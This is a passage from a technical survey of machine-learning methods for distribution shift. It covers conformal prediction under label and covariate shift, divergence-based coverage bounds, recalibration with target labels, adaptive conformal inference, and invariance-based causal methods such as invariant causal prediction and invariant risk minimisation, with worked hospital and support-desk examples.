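*From matrix inversion to constraints* (2026) derives tighter confidence regions for the weights. It uses them for conformal as well as PAC sets, so average coverage also holds at a given sample size when the weights are unknown.

### Calibrating each class separately

Another approach needs no weights and no target data. For each candidate label, the developer applies ordinary split conformal prediction to only the calibration cases with that label. Under label shift, a new pneumonia patient is exchangeable with the old pneumonia patients, so the sets cover at least 90% of pneumonia patients. The same is true of patients without pneumonia, so coverage is at least 90% for any mix of the two groups. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) calls this approach Mondrian conformal prediction.

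Guaranteeing coverage for each class is stricter than guaranteeing it on average, so the sets are often larger, especially if the classes overlap. The method also divides the calibration data among the classes. If a class makes up 10% of 100 calibration cases, its threshold at 90% coverage is the highest of about ten scores, and a class with fewer than nine calibration cases appears in every set.

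Podkopaev and Ramdas compared the methods in a simulation with three overlapping classes. With about 350 calibration cases and no shift, class-by-class calibration gave larger sets than the ordinary method. Under label shift, its sets were about as large as those built with the true weights. With about 100 calibration cases, its sets were again larger.

### When the inputs within a class also change

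All these methods assume that the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Suppose half of the patients at the new hospital have pneumonia, as in the source, but mostly in a mild form. The classifier flags 58% of the patients with pneumonia and only 10% of those without it, who are healthier than before, so it again flags 34% of all patients. Black-box shift estimation again gives a pneumonia rate of 20%, although the true rate is 50% and both weights should be 1.

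Class-by-class calibration avoids the error in the weights, but its guarantee also fails. If mild cases have higher scores than the pneumonia patients in the calibration set, the prediction sets will miss more of the mild cases. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* mentions a 2026 preprint by Siahkali and co-authors that bounds coverage when the inputs within each class change by a limited amount.

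A developer can partly check the label shift assumption without target labels. Lipton and colleagues suggest weighting the source cases by the estimated w(y) and comparing their features with those of the target inputs. If label shift holds, the two sets of features should differ only by sampling error. For example, if the new hospital's X-ray machine makes all images darker, the weighted source images will be brighter than the target images. The share of cases flagged rarely reveals a problem on its own, because two weights can reproduce any share between 20% and 90%. A share of 95% would rule out label shift, unless sampling error could explain it.

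The label shift assumption can be false even when the match is perfect. Suppose the developer has only the classifier's flags as inputs. If label shift holds, a flagged share of 34% means that 20% of patients have pneumonia. If covariate shift holds instead, 82% of flagged patients and 11% of the others still have pneumonia, so the overall rate is 35%. Both explanations fit the unlabelled data exactly, so the developer needs target labels to tell them apart.

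A few target labels can provide evidence for or against a proposed correction. Choi (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Confirmation of Label-Shift Corrections*, considers a developer who fixes the weights in advance, for example from expert knowledge, and then receives target labels one at a time. For each label, the developer divides the probability that the corrected model gave it by the probability from the original model, and multiplies these ratios together. If the original model's probabilities are right, the product has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20, however often the developer checks. In the X-ray example, if the correction is right, the product passes 20 after about 29 labelled patients, by Choi's approximation. A product above 20 supports the correction over making none, but weights that are somewhat too large or too small could also produce one.

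## Guarantees when the shift is unknown but limited, or a few target labels exist

Weighting cases by their inputs or labels works only if the developer knows which part of the distribution has stayed the same. A developer who doesn't know this can still guarantee some coverage by assuming a limit on the size of the change, or by collecting labels from the target distribution. These methods assume less, but they require larger prediction sets or more labels.

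### A limit on the total variation distance

Let TV(P, Q) compare whole cases, including their correct labels. By the definition of the distance, coverage at any fixed threshold is at most TV(P, Q) lower under Q than under P. Averaging over calibration samples gives, for ordinary split conformal prediction,

coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − TV(P, Q)

With a distance of 0.05, a promised coverage of 90% can fall to 85%. The worst case occurs when the shift replaces covered cases, amounting to 5% of all cases, with cases that the sets miss. A promised coverage of 99% can fall to 94%, which means six times as many misses as promised.

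In the support example, the distance was 0.45, so the bound guarantees 45% coverage, while the actual coverage was 72%. Only the scores affect coverage, so the developer can instead use the distance between the two distributions of scores. That distance can be much smaller, for example if the change affects features that the model ignores.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general bound for data that change over time. Each calibration case may have its own distribution P_i, and the developer gives it a weight before seeing the data. If v_i is the case's share of the total weight, which includes a weight of 1 for the new case, and all cases are independent, then

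coverage ≥ 1 − α − 2 Σ v_i · TV(P_i, Q)

The proof swaps the new case with each calibration case in turn and measures how much the swap changes the distribution of the scores. The factor of two appears because each swap affects two positions. If every P_i is 0.05 away from Q, this bound guarantees only about 80% coverage, so the simpler bound is better when all calibration cases come from the same P.

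The general bound is useful when recent cases resemble the new case more than older ones do. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest weighting recent data more heavily. Suppose each case counts 0.99 times as much as the one after it. If the distribution drifts by at most 0.0001 per case, coverage falls by at most two percentage points. After a sudden change of any size, coverage falls by at most 0.99^k, where k is the number of cases since the change. This bound is 50 percentage points after 69 cases and 5 after 300.

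A factor below 0.99 reduces the weight of older cases faster but leaves fewer effective cases. With a factor of 0.9, the calibration weights never add up to more than 9, so their share of the total weight stays below 90%, and guaranteeing 90% coverage requires every set to contain all possible answers.

These weights don't require a density ratio, and the full guarantee still holds if the data are exchangeable. Barber and colleagues tested them by predicting electricity transfers between two Australian states, using two and a half years of records from the 1990s. With a coverage target of 90%, the ordinary method covered 85.2% of the values and the weighted method 89.0%. When they also gave recent data more weight in fitting the model, coverage was 89.3% and the intervals were 7% narrower than the ordinary ones. After they shuffled the records, which removes the drift, all three methods covered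 90% to 91% of the values.

The bound can't certify such a result because nobody can measure the distances. Barber and colleagues argue that rough knowledge of the drift, such as knowing that it is gradual, is usually enough to choose sensible weights. To get a numerical guarantee, the developer has to assume a limit on the drift.

### Sets that cover every distribution within a radius

The developer can enlarge the sets in advance instead of accepting lower coverage. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) measures the size of a shift by an f-divergence, which is the average of f(w) under P, where w is the density ratio and f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. For f(w) = ½(w − 1)², the divergence is half the variance of w under P. The developer chooses a radius ρ, and the sets then reach the promised coverage under every Q whose divergence from P is at most ρ. The labels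 may change as well as the inputs, so the guarantee includes concept shift within that radius.

Finding the threshold is a problem with only one unknown. Suppose a threshold covers a share β of cases under P. The worst distribution within the radius moves as much probability as it can from covered cases to missed ones. With the function above, this lowers coverage to

β − √( 2ρ · β(1 − β) )

The developer raises β until this equals 1 − α and uses the corresponding quantile of the calibration scores, with a small correction for the sample size. The table shows the result for a promised coverage of 90%. The widths are for forecasts with normally distributed errors.

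| Radius ρ | Coverage needed under P | Extra width of the intervals | Fewest calibration cases for a finite threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | none | 9 |
| 0.01 | 93.5% | 12% | 15 |
| 0.1 | 97.3% | 34% | 36 |
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 60% | 118 |
| 2.13 | 99.8% | 86% | 445 |

The last row uses the size of the shift in the support example. When the company knew the new mix of topics, it was enough for the sets to cover 98% of billing questions and 82% of legal questions, which is 97.2% of the old mix. If the company knows only the size of the shift, the sets must cover 99.8% of the old mix, because they must also reach the target coverage under every other shift of that size.

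If the true shift is larger than the chosen radius, coverage falls gradually below the guaranteed level. With a radius of ρ = 0.1 and a true divergence of 0.5, coverage is still at least 81%.

Unlabelled target inputs are not enough to choose ρ, because the correct answers may have changed too. Cauchois and colleagues suggest basing the choice on variation within the calibration data. Their procedure picks random directions in input space and, along each one, finds the slice of data with the worst coverage among slices that are large enough. It then sets ρ so that the prediction sets reach the promised coverage in most of these slices. This assumes that future shifts will be no worse than the differences already present in the data. The researchers call the approach well motivated but heuristic.

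The experiments used new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two collections of labelled photographs. Other researchers had built these test sets by following the original procedures. Ordinary conformal sets covered 88% instead of 95% on the new CIFAR-10 images and 80% instead of 90% on the new ImageNet images. The robust sets had higher coverage on both and were not much larger.

Another test used tabular data with artificial shifts and a fixed radius ρ of 0.01. Average coverage stayed above the promised 95% on five of the nine datasets, even though the shifts on these five had divergences between 0.02 and 3.65, all larger than ρ. These shifts hurt coverage less than the worst shifts of the same size could have.

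### A chosen family of input shifts

A developer may have a good idea of which features will change in frequency, but not by how much. *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) gives a way to build prediction sets for this situation. The developer lists d features of the input, and the sets reach the promised coverage under every covariate shift whose density ratio is a weighted sum of those features. This holds for any number of calibration cases.

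If the features indicate whether a question is about billing or legal matters, the family contains every possible mix of the two, so the sets must cover at least 90% of questions on each topic. Groups may overlap, so the company could also add the customer's country or language. If the features are a constant and the length of the question, the family contains shifts in which the density ratio rises or falls linearly with length, but not one in which the ratio doubles with every ten words.

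The method replaces the single threshold with a threshold function g(x), which is also a weighted sum of the features.

1. For a new question x and a candidate answer y, the developer adds the score s(x, y) to the n calibration scores.
2. The developer fits g to all n + 1 scores by quantile regression. Each score above g costs 1 − α per unit of distance and each score below it costs α, so about a share 1 − α of the scores end up at or below g.
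3. The set includes y if s(x, y) is at most g(x).

At the best fit, moving g slightly in the direction of any feature cannot reduce the loss. So, apart from scores that lie exactly on g, the covered share of the n + 1 cases is 1 − α under every weighting in the family. The new case is exchangeable with the others, so its coverage, averaged with the same weights, is also 1 − α.

If the scores have a continuous distribution and there are d groups, coverage within a group exceeds the guaranteed level by at most d / ((n + 1) × the group's share of P). With 1,000 calibration cases, two topics and a 5% share of legal questions, this limit is about 4 percentage points, so a 90% guarantee gives legal questions between 90% and 94% coverage.

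Guaranteeing coverage under every covariate shift would require guaranteeing it for each individual input. Gibbs and colleagues cite proofs that no method can do this in finite samples without further assumptions. If the list has more features than there are cases, g can fit every score exactly, and the prediction sets then include every possible label. For very rich families of shifts, Gibbs and colleagues therefore penalize complicated functions g. Coverage can then fall below the promised level, but they give a formula for the shortfall under each shift, and the developer can estimate this shortfall from the data. In a simulation with two such shifts, the estimated coverage matched the observed coverage.

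All of this assumes covariate shift. If the correct reply to some questions changes, the 90% guarantee no longer holds on either topic. A guarantee that holds within an f-divergence radius still covers some changes of this kind.

### Pseudo-labels for target inputs

At the hospital whose pneumonia patients had milder cases than before, the X-rays within each class changed while the share of pneumonia patients did not. An f-divergence radius can allow for such a change, but methods that assume covariate shift or label shift generally can't. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) studies this kind of shift. In its setting, the developer has unlabelled target inputs and runs split conformal prediction with the classifier's own predictions for them, called pseudo-labels, in place of the correct labels.

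They assume that the class frequencies stay the same and that the inputs within each class move by a limited distance, as when a sensor can distort an image only so much. They also assume that the classifier's margin, by which the correct class beats its strongest rival, changes by at most L per unit of distance. If inputs move by m on average, then

coverage under Q ≥ 1 − α − ramp loss under P − L · m

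The ramp loss counts 1 for every error and a fraction for every correct answer with a margin below 1, so it is never smaller than the error rate. With a ramp loss of 5%, L = 2 and m = 0.03, a nominal coverage of 90% becomes a guaranteed coverage of 79%. Pseudo-labels always have the best score, so unless the threshold is infinite, the prediction sets contain at most one answer and their coverage cannot exceed the classifier's accuracy.

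Siahkali and colleagues improve on this by replacing the pseudo-labels of uncertain inputs with random labels. This raises the threshold, so coverage is never lower than with plain pseudo-labels. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 images with altered appearance and added noise, for a nominal coverage of 80%. The average number of answers per set is in brackets.

| Strength of the noise | Labelled source data | Pseudo-labels | Partly random pseudo-labels | Labelled target data |
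|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 76% (0.9) | 70% (0.8) | 90% (1.5) | 80% (1.0) |
| 0.9 | 52% (0.9) | 49% (0.8) | 91% (3.8) | 80% (2.3) |
| 1.5 | 30% (0.8) | 29% (0.8) | 78% (4.8) | 80% (5.1) |

Plain pseudo-labels did no better than the old labelled data here. Random labels helped a lot, but their coverage was too high at moderate noise and only 53% on a handwritten-digit dataset with strong noise. Their guarantee also starts below the nominal level, and without target labels the developer cannot verify that the random labels make up the difference.

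### Recalibrating on target labels

With 100 labelled cases from the target distribution, the developer needs no assumption about the shift. The developer discards the old calibration set and runs ordinary split conformal prediction on the new cases. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the 91st smallest of the 100 scores. Average coverage is then at least 90%, however much the inputs, label frequencies or correct answers changed.

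The coverage that a particular developer obtains depends on its sample. Replace each score with the share of target cases that have a score at or below it. If the scores have no ties, these shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the scores. The coverage of the sets is the share that belongs to the threshold, so it behaves like the 91st smallest of 100 random numbers between 0 and 1. For it to equal c, 90 numbers must be below c, 9 above it and one at c, so its probability density is proportional to

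c^90 · (1 − c)^9

Coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters 91 and 10, which has a mean of 90.1% and a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. About one developer in eighteen would end up with coverage below 85%. A developer who wants at least 90% coverage with 95% confidence can use the 96th score instead of the 91st.

The old model still affects the size of the sets. If the two labels of a binary task are swapped, a formerly accurate model gives the correct label a poor score almost every time. Recalibration then raises the threshold until nearly every set contains both labels. These sets have the promised coverage but are useless until the developer retrains the model.

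The 100 cases must also be a random sample of the target, so the developer can't use only questions from customers who complained. If the target changes again, the developer needs new labels.

Old calibration data can still be the better choice if the developer knows that the shift is tiny. With 1,000 old cases, the standard deviation of coverage is one percentage point, and a distance of 0.01 can lower coverage by at most one more point.

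### How many labels each class needs

One hundred target labels are enough to guarantee coverage on average, but not for every class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* examines how many target labels a guarantee for every class requires, and whether a developer could get one without target labels.

Returning every possible label always gives full coverage, so the paper examines when smaller sets are possible. Suppose the new hospital's X-rays are of two kinds, A and B, and the classifier gives pneumonia a very low probability for kind A. Pneumonia may occur only among kind B or among both kinds. Both possibilities are consistent with the same source labels and the same unlabelled X-rays, so collecting more unlabelled X-rays doesn't help. To cover pneumonia patients in both cases, the hospital has to include "pneumonia" in many sets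 for kind A, which is unnecessary if pneumonia occurs only among kind B. The paper proves that every method without target labels faces this choice between coverage and small sets when the shift is unrestricted. The earlier impossibility theorems for classification showed a similar limit for learners.

With target labels, the paper sets a separate threshold for each class from an exact binomial calculation. For K classes, the thresholds all reach the promised coverage with probability at least 1 − δ. A class gets a finite threshold only if it has at least

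ln(2K/δ) / ln(1/(1 − α))

labelled cases. At 90% coverage and 95% confidence, this is 42 per class for two classes and 74 for sixty. If the hospital labels patients at random and 20% of them have pneumonia, it has to label about 210 on average to find 42 with the disease.

More labels bring the thresholds closer to the smallest valid ones. To get within ε of them for all classes at once, the total number of labels must grow in proportion to K ln(K) / ε², so halving ε takes four times as many labels. The paper proves that this rate is sufficient if scores near the threshold are not too sparse, and necessary when the developer fixes the number of labels per class in advance.

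In its experiments, coverage was sometimes good on average but very poor for single classes. An image classifier calibrated on clip art had 98% coverage on photographs of the same 65 classes of object, but only 19% for the worst class. Using the clip art to set a separate threshold for each class raised the worst-class coverage to 86% and doubled the size of the prediction sets. For action recognition with different sensors, separate thresholds from the source data still left coverage of the worst class near zero.

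Requiring confidence in every class at once also makes the sets larger. On a task with 60 actions, the thresholds from 79 target labels per class gave sets 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary class-by-class calibration on the same labels, which has no such joint guarantee. With 149 labels per class, or 8,940 in total, the sets were still 2.25 times as large.

### Labels that arrive after each prediction

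Sometimes the correct answer becomes known shortly after each prediction, as with forecasts of tomorrow's electricity demand. Adaptive conformal inference, which Barber and colleagues trace to a 2021 paper by Gibbs and Candès, uses this feedback to correct the sets continually. Let α_t be the miss rate that the method aims for in round t, and let e_t be 1 if the set missed the correct answer and 0 otherwise. In its simplest form, the update is

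α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − e_t)

where γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and each success raises it by 0.001.

Adding up the updates over T rounds shows that the observed miss rate exceeds α by exactly

(α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT)

If α_t falls to zero or below, the set contains every answer and cannot miss, so α_t rises again. Therefore, α_t never falls below −γ. Starting from α_1 = 0.1, the miss rate is at most 11.1% over the first 1,000 rounds and at most 10.1% over the first 10,000. The argument uses no probability, so it holds for any sequence of cases, even one an adversary chose.

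The guarantee applies to the average over a long run, and coverage in a particular period can be much worse. Suppose an easy stretch of 400 straight successes has raised α_t from 0.1 to 0.5. The sets are now small, and if difficult cases follow, up to 60 of the next 100 sets can miss. The long-run average stays close to 90% because the easy stretch had fewer misses than expected. A larger γ shortens the recovery but makes set sizes fluctuate more.

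The average also guarantees nothing about a single case. Returning every possible answer in nine rounds out of ten and no answer in the tenth would also give 90% coverage, without using the inputs. To use the method, the support company would have to learn the correct reply to every question soon after the assistant answered it.

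## Invariance and causal mechanisms as grounds for transfer

Knowledge of causes and effects can suggest which part of a distribution will stay the same when the rest changes. A causal mechanism, the process by which causes produce an effect, often stays the same when the causes become more or less common. If more people catch flu, for example, it still produces the same symptoms.

### Predicting effects and predicting causes

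In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) assume that the distribution of a cause, P(C), contains no information about the mechanism that produces its effect, P(E | C). If one changes, there is therefore no reason to expect the other to change too. In one of their examples, the mechanism that splices genetic sequences in cells may be the same in different species even though the sequences differ.

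In causal prediction, the input causes the label. The support assistant is an example, since the question and the company's rules determine the right reply. The mechanism is P(y | x), and a change in the distribution of inputs does not affect it, so the result is covariate shift. In anticausal prediction, the label causes the input. Someone who intends to write a 7 produces an image of a 7, and pneumonia produces shadows on an X-ray. The mechanism is P(x | y), so a change in how often each label occurs gives label shift.

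Schölkopf and colleagues say that they prove no theorems, and their assumption can fail. A company that starts to receive many legal questions may rewrite its legal replies, so the change in inputs also changes the mechanism. Selection can also change both the distribution of the cause and the mechanism, for example if a hospital admits patients based on both their disease and their X-ray. The developer must also know which variable is the cause, because this cannot be determined from data on two variables without further assumptions.

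Many models use causes and effects of the label together. In that case, if the effects depend on the causes only through the label,

P(y | causes, effects) is proportional to P(y | causes) · P(effects | y)

*Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) shows that covariate shift holds for all the features together when only the frequencies of the causes change, but that it generally does not hold when P(effects | y) changes.

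### A forecast that relies on an effect

Suppose the support company forecasts how many questions each of its offices will receive in a day. It knows the number of new customers, X, and the average waiting time, Z. New customers cause questions, and questions cause waiting. Measured as differences from their usual values, in suitable units, the variables follow

Y = X + U and Z = bY + V

where Y is the number of questions and X, U and V are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. The number b depends on staffing. At office A, b is 1, so busy days have long waits. At office B, b is 0.5. A new office calls in so many extra staff on busy days that b is −1, and waits are shorter when there are more questions.

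| Forecast of Y | Squared error, office A | Office B | New office |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| X/2 + Z/2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 3.50 |
| 2Z/3 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 6.00 |
| Always the average, 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The second forecast is the best possible one at office A. At the new office it is worse than a forecast that ignores all the data, because the relation between waiting time and the label is reversed there. Waiting time is a spurious feature, meaning that its relation to the label does not hold everywhere the company will use the forecast. The forecast from new customers alone has the same error everywhere.

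### Invariant causal prediction

A developer who doesn't know which features are causes can look for relations that stay the same in several environments, which are datasets collected under different conditions. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, proposed the following procedure:

1. For every subset of the features, test at level α whether a single regression on those features fits all environments, with the same coefficients and the same distribution of errors.
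2. Report only the features that belong to every subset that passes.

With probability at least 1 − α, the procedure reports only direct causes of the label. The full set of direct causes fits all environments, so a valid test rejects it with probability at most α. If that set passes, every reported feature must belong to it, because the procedure reports only features shared by all passing subsets.

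With unlimited data from offices A and B, the test rejects both subsets that contain Z. The regression on X and Z has different coefficients in the two offices, and the regression on Z alone has different error variances. The subset {X} passes, but so does the empty subset, because Y has the same distribution in both offices. The procedure therefore reports nothing. Suppose a third office, C, has the same staffing as A but more new customers on average. The average of Y is then higher in C, so the empty subset fails and the procedure reports X.

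With only one environment, the method returns an empty set unless a test makes a false rejection. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) likewise describes the method's answer as conservative when the environments do not disturb enough of the relevant mechanisms. Peters and colleagues also require that no environment changes the mechanism that produces Y, and they develop the method mainly for linear models without hidden common causes. The computation needed to test every subset grows quickly with the number of features, since 30 features have about a billion subsets.

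*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) shows that, if the environments differ enough, the invariant subsets are exactly those that contain every direct cause of the label and nothing that the label influences. These subsets may include or omit any other feature, so there can be many of them, and the smallest is the set of direct causes. The result requires two kinds of difference between environments, and either can be present without the other. One has to rule out subsets that include an effect of the label, as the staffing at office B did, and the other has to rule out subsets that lack a direct cause, as the extra customers at office C did.

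The guarantee also requires a valid test of invariance, which is hard to obtain when the relation can take any form. In Patel's calibration study, two natural test designs rejected truly invariant subsets 49% and 100% of the time, at a nominal level of 5%. The design he chose rejected them less often, but still above the nominal level. When a test rejects too often, the full set of direct causes may fail it, and the proof above then no longer applies.

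*Bayesian Invariance Modeling of Multi-Environment Data* (2025) replaces the tests with a probability for each subset. How quickly these probabilities concentrate on the right subset depends on both the amount of data and how much the environments differ, so more data from nearly identical environments may help little.

### The best worst case

Finding causes and predicting well are different goals. If all environments are identical, invariant causal prediction selects no features, although using every feature would predict best. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, therefore look for an invariant subset S of the features that predicts well, whether or not its members are causes. They predict y by its average given the features in S and ignore the rest.

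They prove that predicting the average of y given x_S, where x_S stands for the features in S, minimizes the worst-case squared error over all targets that share the source's P(y | x_S). Replacing the features outside S with unrelated noise in any such target gives a new target with the same P(y | x_S), and no predictor does better on this new target than the average of y given x_S. That average has the same error on both targets because it ignores the replaced features. Any other predictor's worst-case error is therefore at least as large.

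The theorem has three conditions:

- P(y | x_S) is the same in all training environments,
- it is also the same in the target, and
- y is a linear function of x_S plus noise that has the same distribution everywhere.

A more general version does not assume the linear relation. When the relation is linear, the predictor's error is the same in every allowed target, even one with larger values of x_S than any in the source, so overlap is unnecessary.

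The worst case covers every possible relation between y and the remaining features, which can make the predictor too cautious. If the company knew that b would stay between 0.5 and 1, it could use X/2 + Z/2, whose error would never exceed 0.88. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues also compare average target errors in a model like the office example. If b varies across environments with mean zero, a regression on all features from the pooled data has an average target error at least as high as the invariant predictor's. If the mean is not zero, this holds only when b varies enough.

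Among the subsets that pass the test, they choose the one with the smallest error on held-out data from the training environments. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) instead proposes choosing the invariant subset with the smallest worst-case error.

### Invariant risk minimisation

Searching for subsets of input variables makes little sense for images, because no single pixel causes the label. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, instead train a representation, a function Φ that turns the input into new features. They look for the Φ with the lowest error among those for which the same final classifier is optimal in every training environment.

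This is hard to compute, so in practice they fold the final classifier into the model f and minimise

Σ_e [ R_e(f) + κ · D_e(f)² ]

Here R_e(f) is the average loss in environment e, κ is the weight of the penalty, and D_e(f) is the slope of R_e(w · f) at w = 1. The slope is zero if rescaling the model's output cannot reduce the loss. For the forecast X/2 + Z/2, the slope is zero at office A, but at office B the company could reduce the error by multiplying the forecast by 1.14, so the penalty there is positive. For the forecast X, the penalty is zero at both offices.

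The forecast 2Z/3 also has zero penalty, because 2/3 is the best coefficient for waiting time at both offices. Its average error over the two is 1, the same as that of X, so both forecasts have the same objective value. At the new office, however, its error is 6, compared with 3.5 for X/2 + Z/2. Invariant causal prediction rejected waiting time because it also compares the error variances. Arjovsky and colleagues deliberately leave the variances out, because the noise in the label may differ between environments even when the causal relation does not.

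Office C resolves the tie, because the best coefficient for waiting time there is 3/4. This agrees with a theorem of Arjovsky and colleagues for linear models. With d observed features and a representation that keeps r independent combinations of them, invariance in the training environments extends to all environments if there are at least

d − r + d/r

training environments that differ sufficiently. For d = 2 and r = 1, this is three. For 1,000 features it is 1,999 if r = 1 and 502 if r = 500. Arjovsky and colleagues call the theorem pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments, and they have no such guarantee for non-linear models.

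The best-known experiment in "Invariant Risk Minimization" uses handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, but it is flipped at random in 25% of cases, so shape alone can predict it with at most 75% accuracy. Each digit is also coloured red or green. Colour agrees with the label in 80% of cases in one training environment and 90% in the other, but in only 10% of test cases.

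| Ideal classifier | First training environment | Second training environment | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour only | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| Shape only | 75% | 75% | 75% |

If the two training environments are the same size, colour predicts the label correctly in 85% of the pooled cases. When colour and shape disagree, colour is more often right, so a classifier with the lowest training error follows colour and fails on the test data. Invariant risk minimisation is supposed to detect that the reliability of colour varies between environments.

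### Objections to invariant risk minimisation

Kamath and colleagues reran this experiment in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021). With squared loss, the method did much better in the test environment than ordinary training, though not quite as well as the best invariant predictor. But choosing among the trained models by their results in the training environments would have selected one that did notably worse on the test than a predictor that ignores the input. The successful setup also depended on careful tuning. According to *Fishr* (2021), the original settings came from a random search over 50 trials and included a penalty weight of about 91,000.

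Kamath and colleagues also show that the practical objective can miss the intended invariance and do worse than ordinary training, even on simple problems with unlimited data. The forecast from waiting time has the same fault. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) reports tests of the original code on other versions of the coloured digits. In these tests, invariant risk minimisation never beat ordinary training, while a model trained on grey images worked perfectly.

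The objection of Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, concerns the number of environments. In their model, each case has some features whose relation to the label is fixed and d_e features whose relation to it varies. The developer has unlimited data from E environments. For linear models they prove that the method

- finds the best invariant predictor if E is greater than d_e, and
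- relies on the varying features if E is at most d_e.

In the second case, the developer can combine the varying features so that the combination has the same relation to the label in all E environments. This is possible because each environment imposes one condition, and there are at least as many adjustable weights as conditions. The combination can have a lower training error than the best invariant predictor, in which case it scores better on the objective. Ten hospitals would not be enough if X-rays differed between hospitals in 100 ways. The exact number of environments needed depends on the model, since two offices were too few for a single spurious feature in the forecasting example.

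For non-linear models, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that behaves like the best invariant one on nearly all training cases and like an ordinarily trained one on inputs far from them. The invariance penalty is nearly the same for this predictor as for the best invariant one, because it is computed only on the training environments. If the varying features reverse their relation to the label in a target environment far from the training data, the predictor's accuracy is close to zero. They extend their results to several alternatives to invariant risk minimisation.

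Later methods have tried to identify the causal features more directly. In experiments with artificially coloured images, the iCaRL method from *Nonlinear Invariant Risk Minimization* (2021) was nearly as accurate as a model trained on grey images. Colour was the only spurious feature the researchers added, so the experiments do not answer the objection about many spurious features.

### Representations trained to look alike

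Another approach matches the distribution of the representation across the source and target. A common version trains a domain classifier to distinguish source from target data, and trains a second network to change the representation until the domain classifier does no better than chance. The developer also trains a label classifier on the source. This reduces the source error and the divergence, but not λ, the lowest combined error of any single classifier on both distributions.

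Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give the counterexample mentioned earlier. Source inputs are spread evenly from −1 to 0 and have the label 1 above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly from 1 to 2 and have the label 1 below 1.5. A classifier that answers 1 between −0.5 and 1.5 is right on both. Now let the representation add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both distributions then run evenly from 0 to 1 and match perfectly. But the label 1 belongs to the upper half in the source and to the lower half in the target, so any classifier is wrong at each point in exactly one of them:

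source error + target error = 1

Any classifier with zero source error therefore has a target error of 100%, and λ has risen from 0 to 1. Covariate shift held for the original inputs, but the representation creates a concept shift by mapping different inputs to the same point.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a lower bound for two-label tasks whose label frequencies differ between source and target. If the representation has the same distribution in both, the source and target errors add up to at least half the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the label frequencies, which ranges from 0 to 1. For the earlier hospitals, where 50% and 20% of patients had pneumonia, the bound is 3.7%.

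Counting the flagged patients gives a stronger limit. Because the representations match, the classifier flags the same share s of patients at both hospitals. Its error at each hospital is at least the difference between s and the share of patients with the disease, which is 50% at the first and 20% at the second, so the two errors add up to at least 30%. Matching the distributions therefore makes a perfect classifier impossible, even if the original X-rays show the disease clearly. The X-ray classifier from the label shift example, which does not match the distributions, had errors of 15% and 18%, and their total of 33% is only slightly above this minimum.

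Both limits are zero in the counterexample, where half of all cases have label 1 in both distributions, so neither limit explains it. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this for their own bound. They also trained such networks to transfer between three collections of digit images with different label frequencies. In all four transfers they plotted, target accuracy rose quickly in fewer than ten iterations, then gradually fell while source accuracy kept rising.

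Matching distributions can also remove features that should stay. Office C has more new customers than office A, so a representation with the same distribution in both offices could not keep X unchanged. Invariant risk minimisation does not require matching distributions. It compares the relation between representation and label, and lets the representation's distribution change.

### What past environments cannot confirm

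If P(y | x_S) is the same in the target as in the source, covariate shift holds for the features in S. For a model that uses only these features, the developer can apply importance weighting or weighted conformal prediction with weights that depend on x_S alone. These methods then require overlap only for x_S.

Data from past environments can show that a relation is not invariant, but not that it will hold in the next environment. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues call its extension to the target a strong assumption that training data cannot test, and they believe that nothing useful can be proved about an unseen target without such an assumption. Suppose the relation Y = X + U held at every earlier office, but the company opens a new one with an online help page, where each new customer asks half as many questions. The relation has changed, but the number of new customers can't be used to detect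 this. Patel points out that a test of invariance applies only to inputs that occur in all environments, because the label could follow any rule where an environment has no cases.

Recent work weakens some requirements but keeps this one in some form. *Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (2026) needs only one dataset, which it reweights to imitate several environments. Its robustness guarantee for a fixed predictor covers changes in input frequencies that preserve P(y | x) and the distribution of the label given the prediction. Its goodness-of-fit test can detect a lack of invariance, but the separate condition that identifies the causal predictor cannot, in general, be tested.

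*Partial Invariance for Classification under Structural Causal Models* (2026) allows the mechanism that generates the label to vary between environments, and splits the label's distribution into a stable part and a changing part. Its guarantee for test performance depends on how far the supposedly stable part deviates from invariance. The developer can estimate that deviation among past environments, but estimating it for a new target requires correct labels from that target.

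## Experiments on benchmarks with real shifts

Most of the theorems so far depend on assumptions that a developer cannot check before using a system. Researchers can check them afterwards on labeled datasets that cover several domains, such as hospitals, regions or years. They train a system on some domains, hide the labels of another, calculate a bound or prediction for the system's error there, and then use the hidden labels to measure the actual error. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) collects such datasets, including tissue slides from different hospitals and satellite images from different years.

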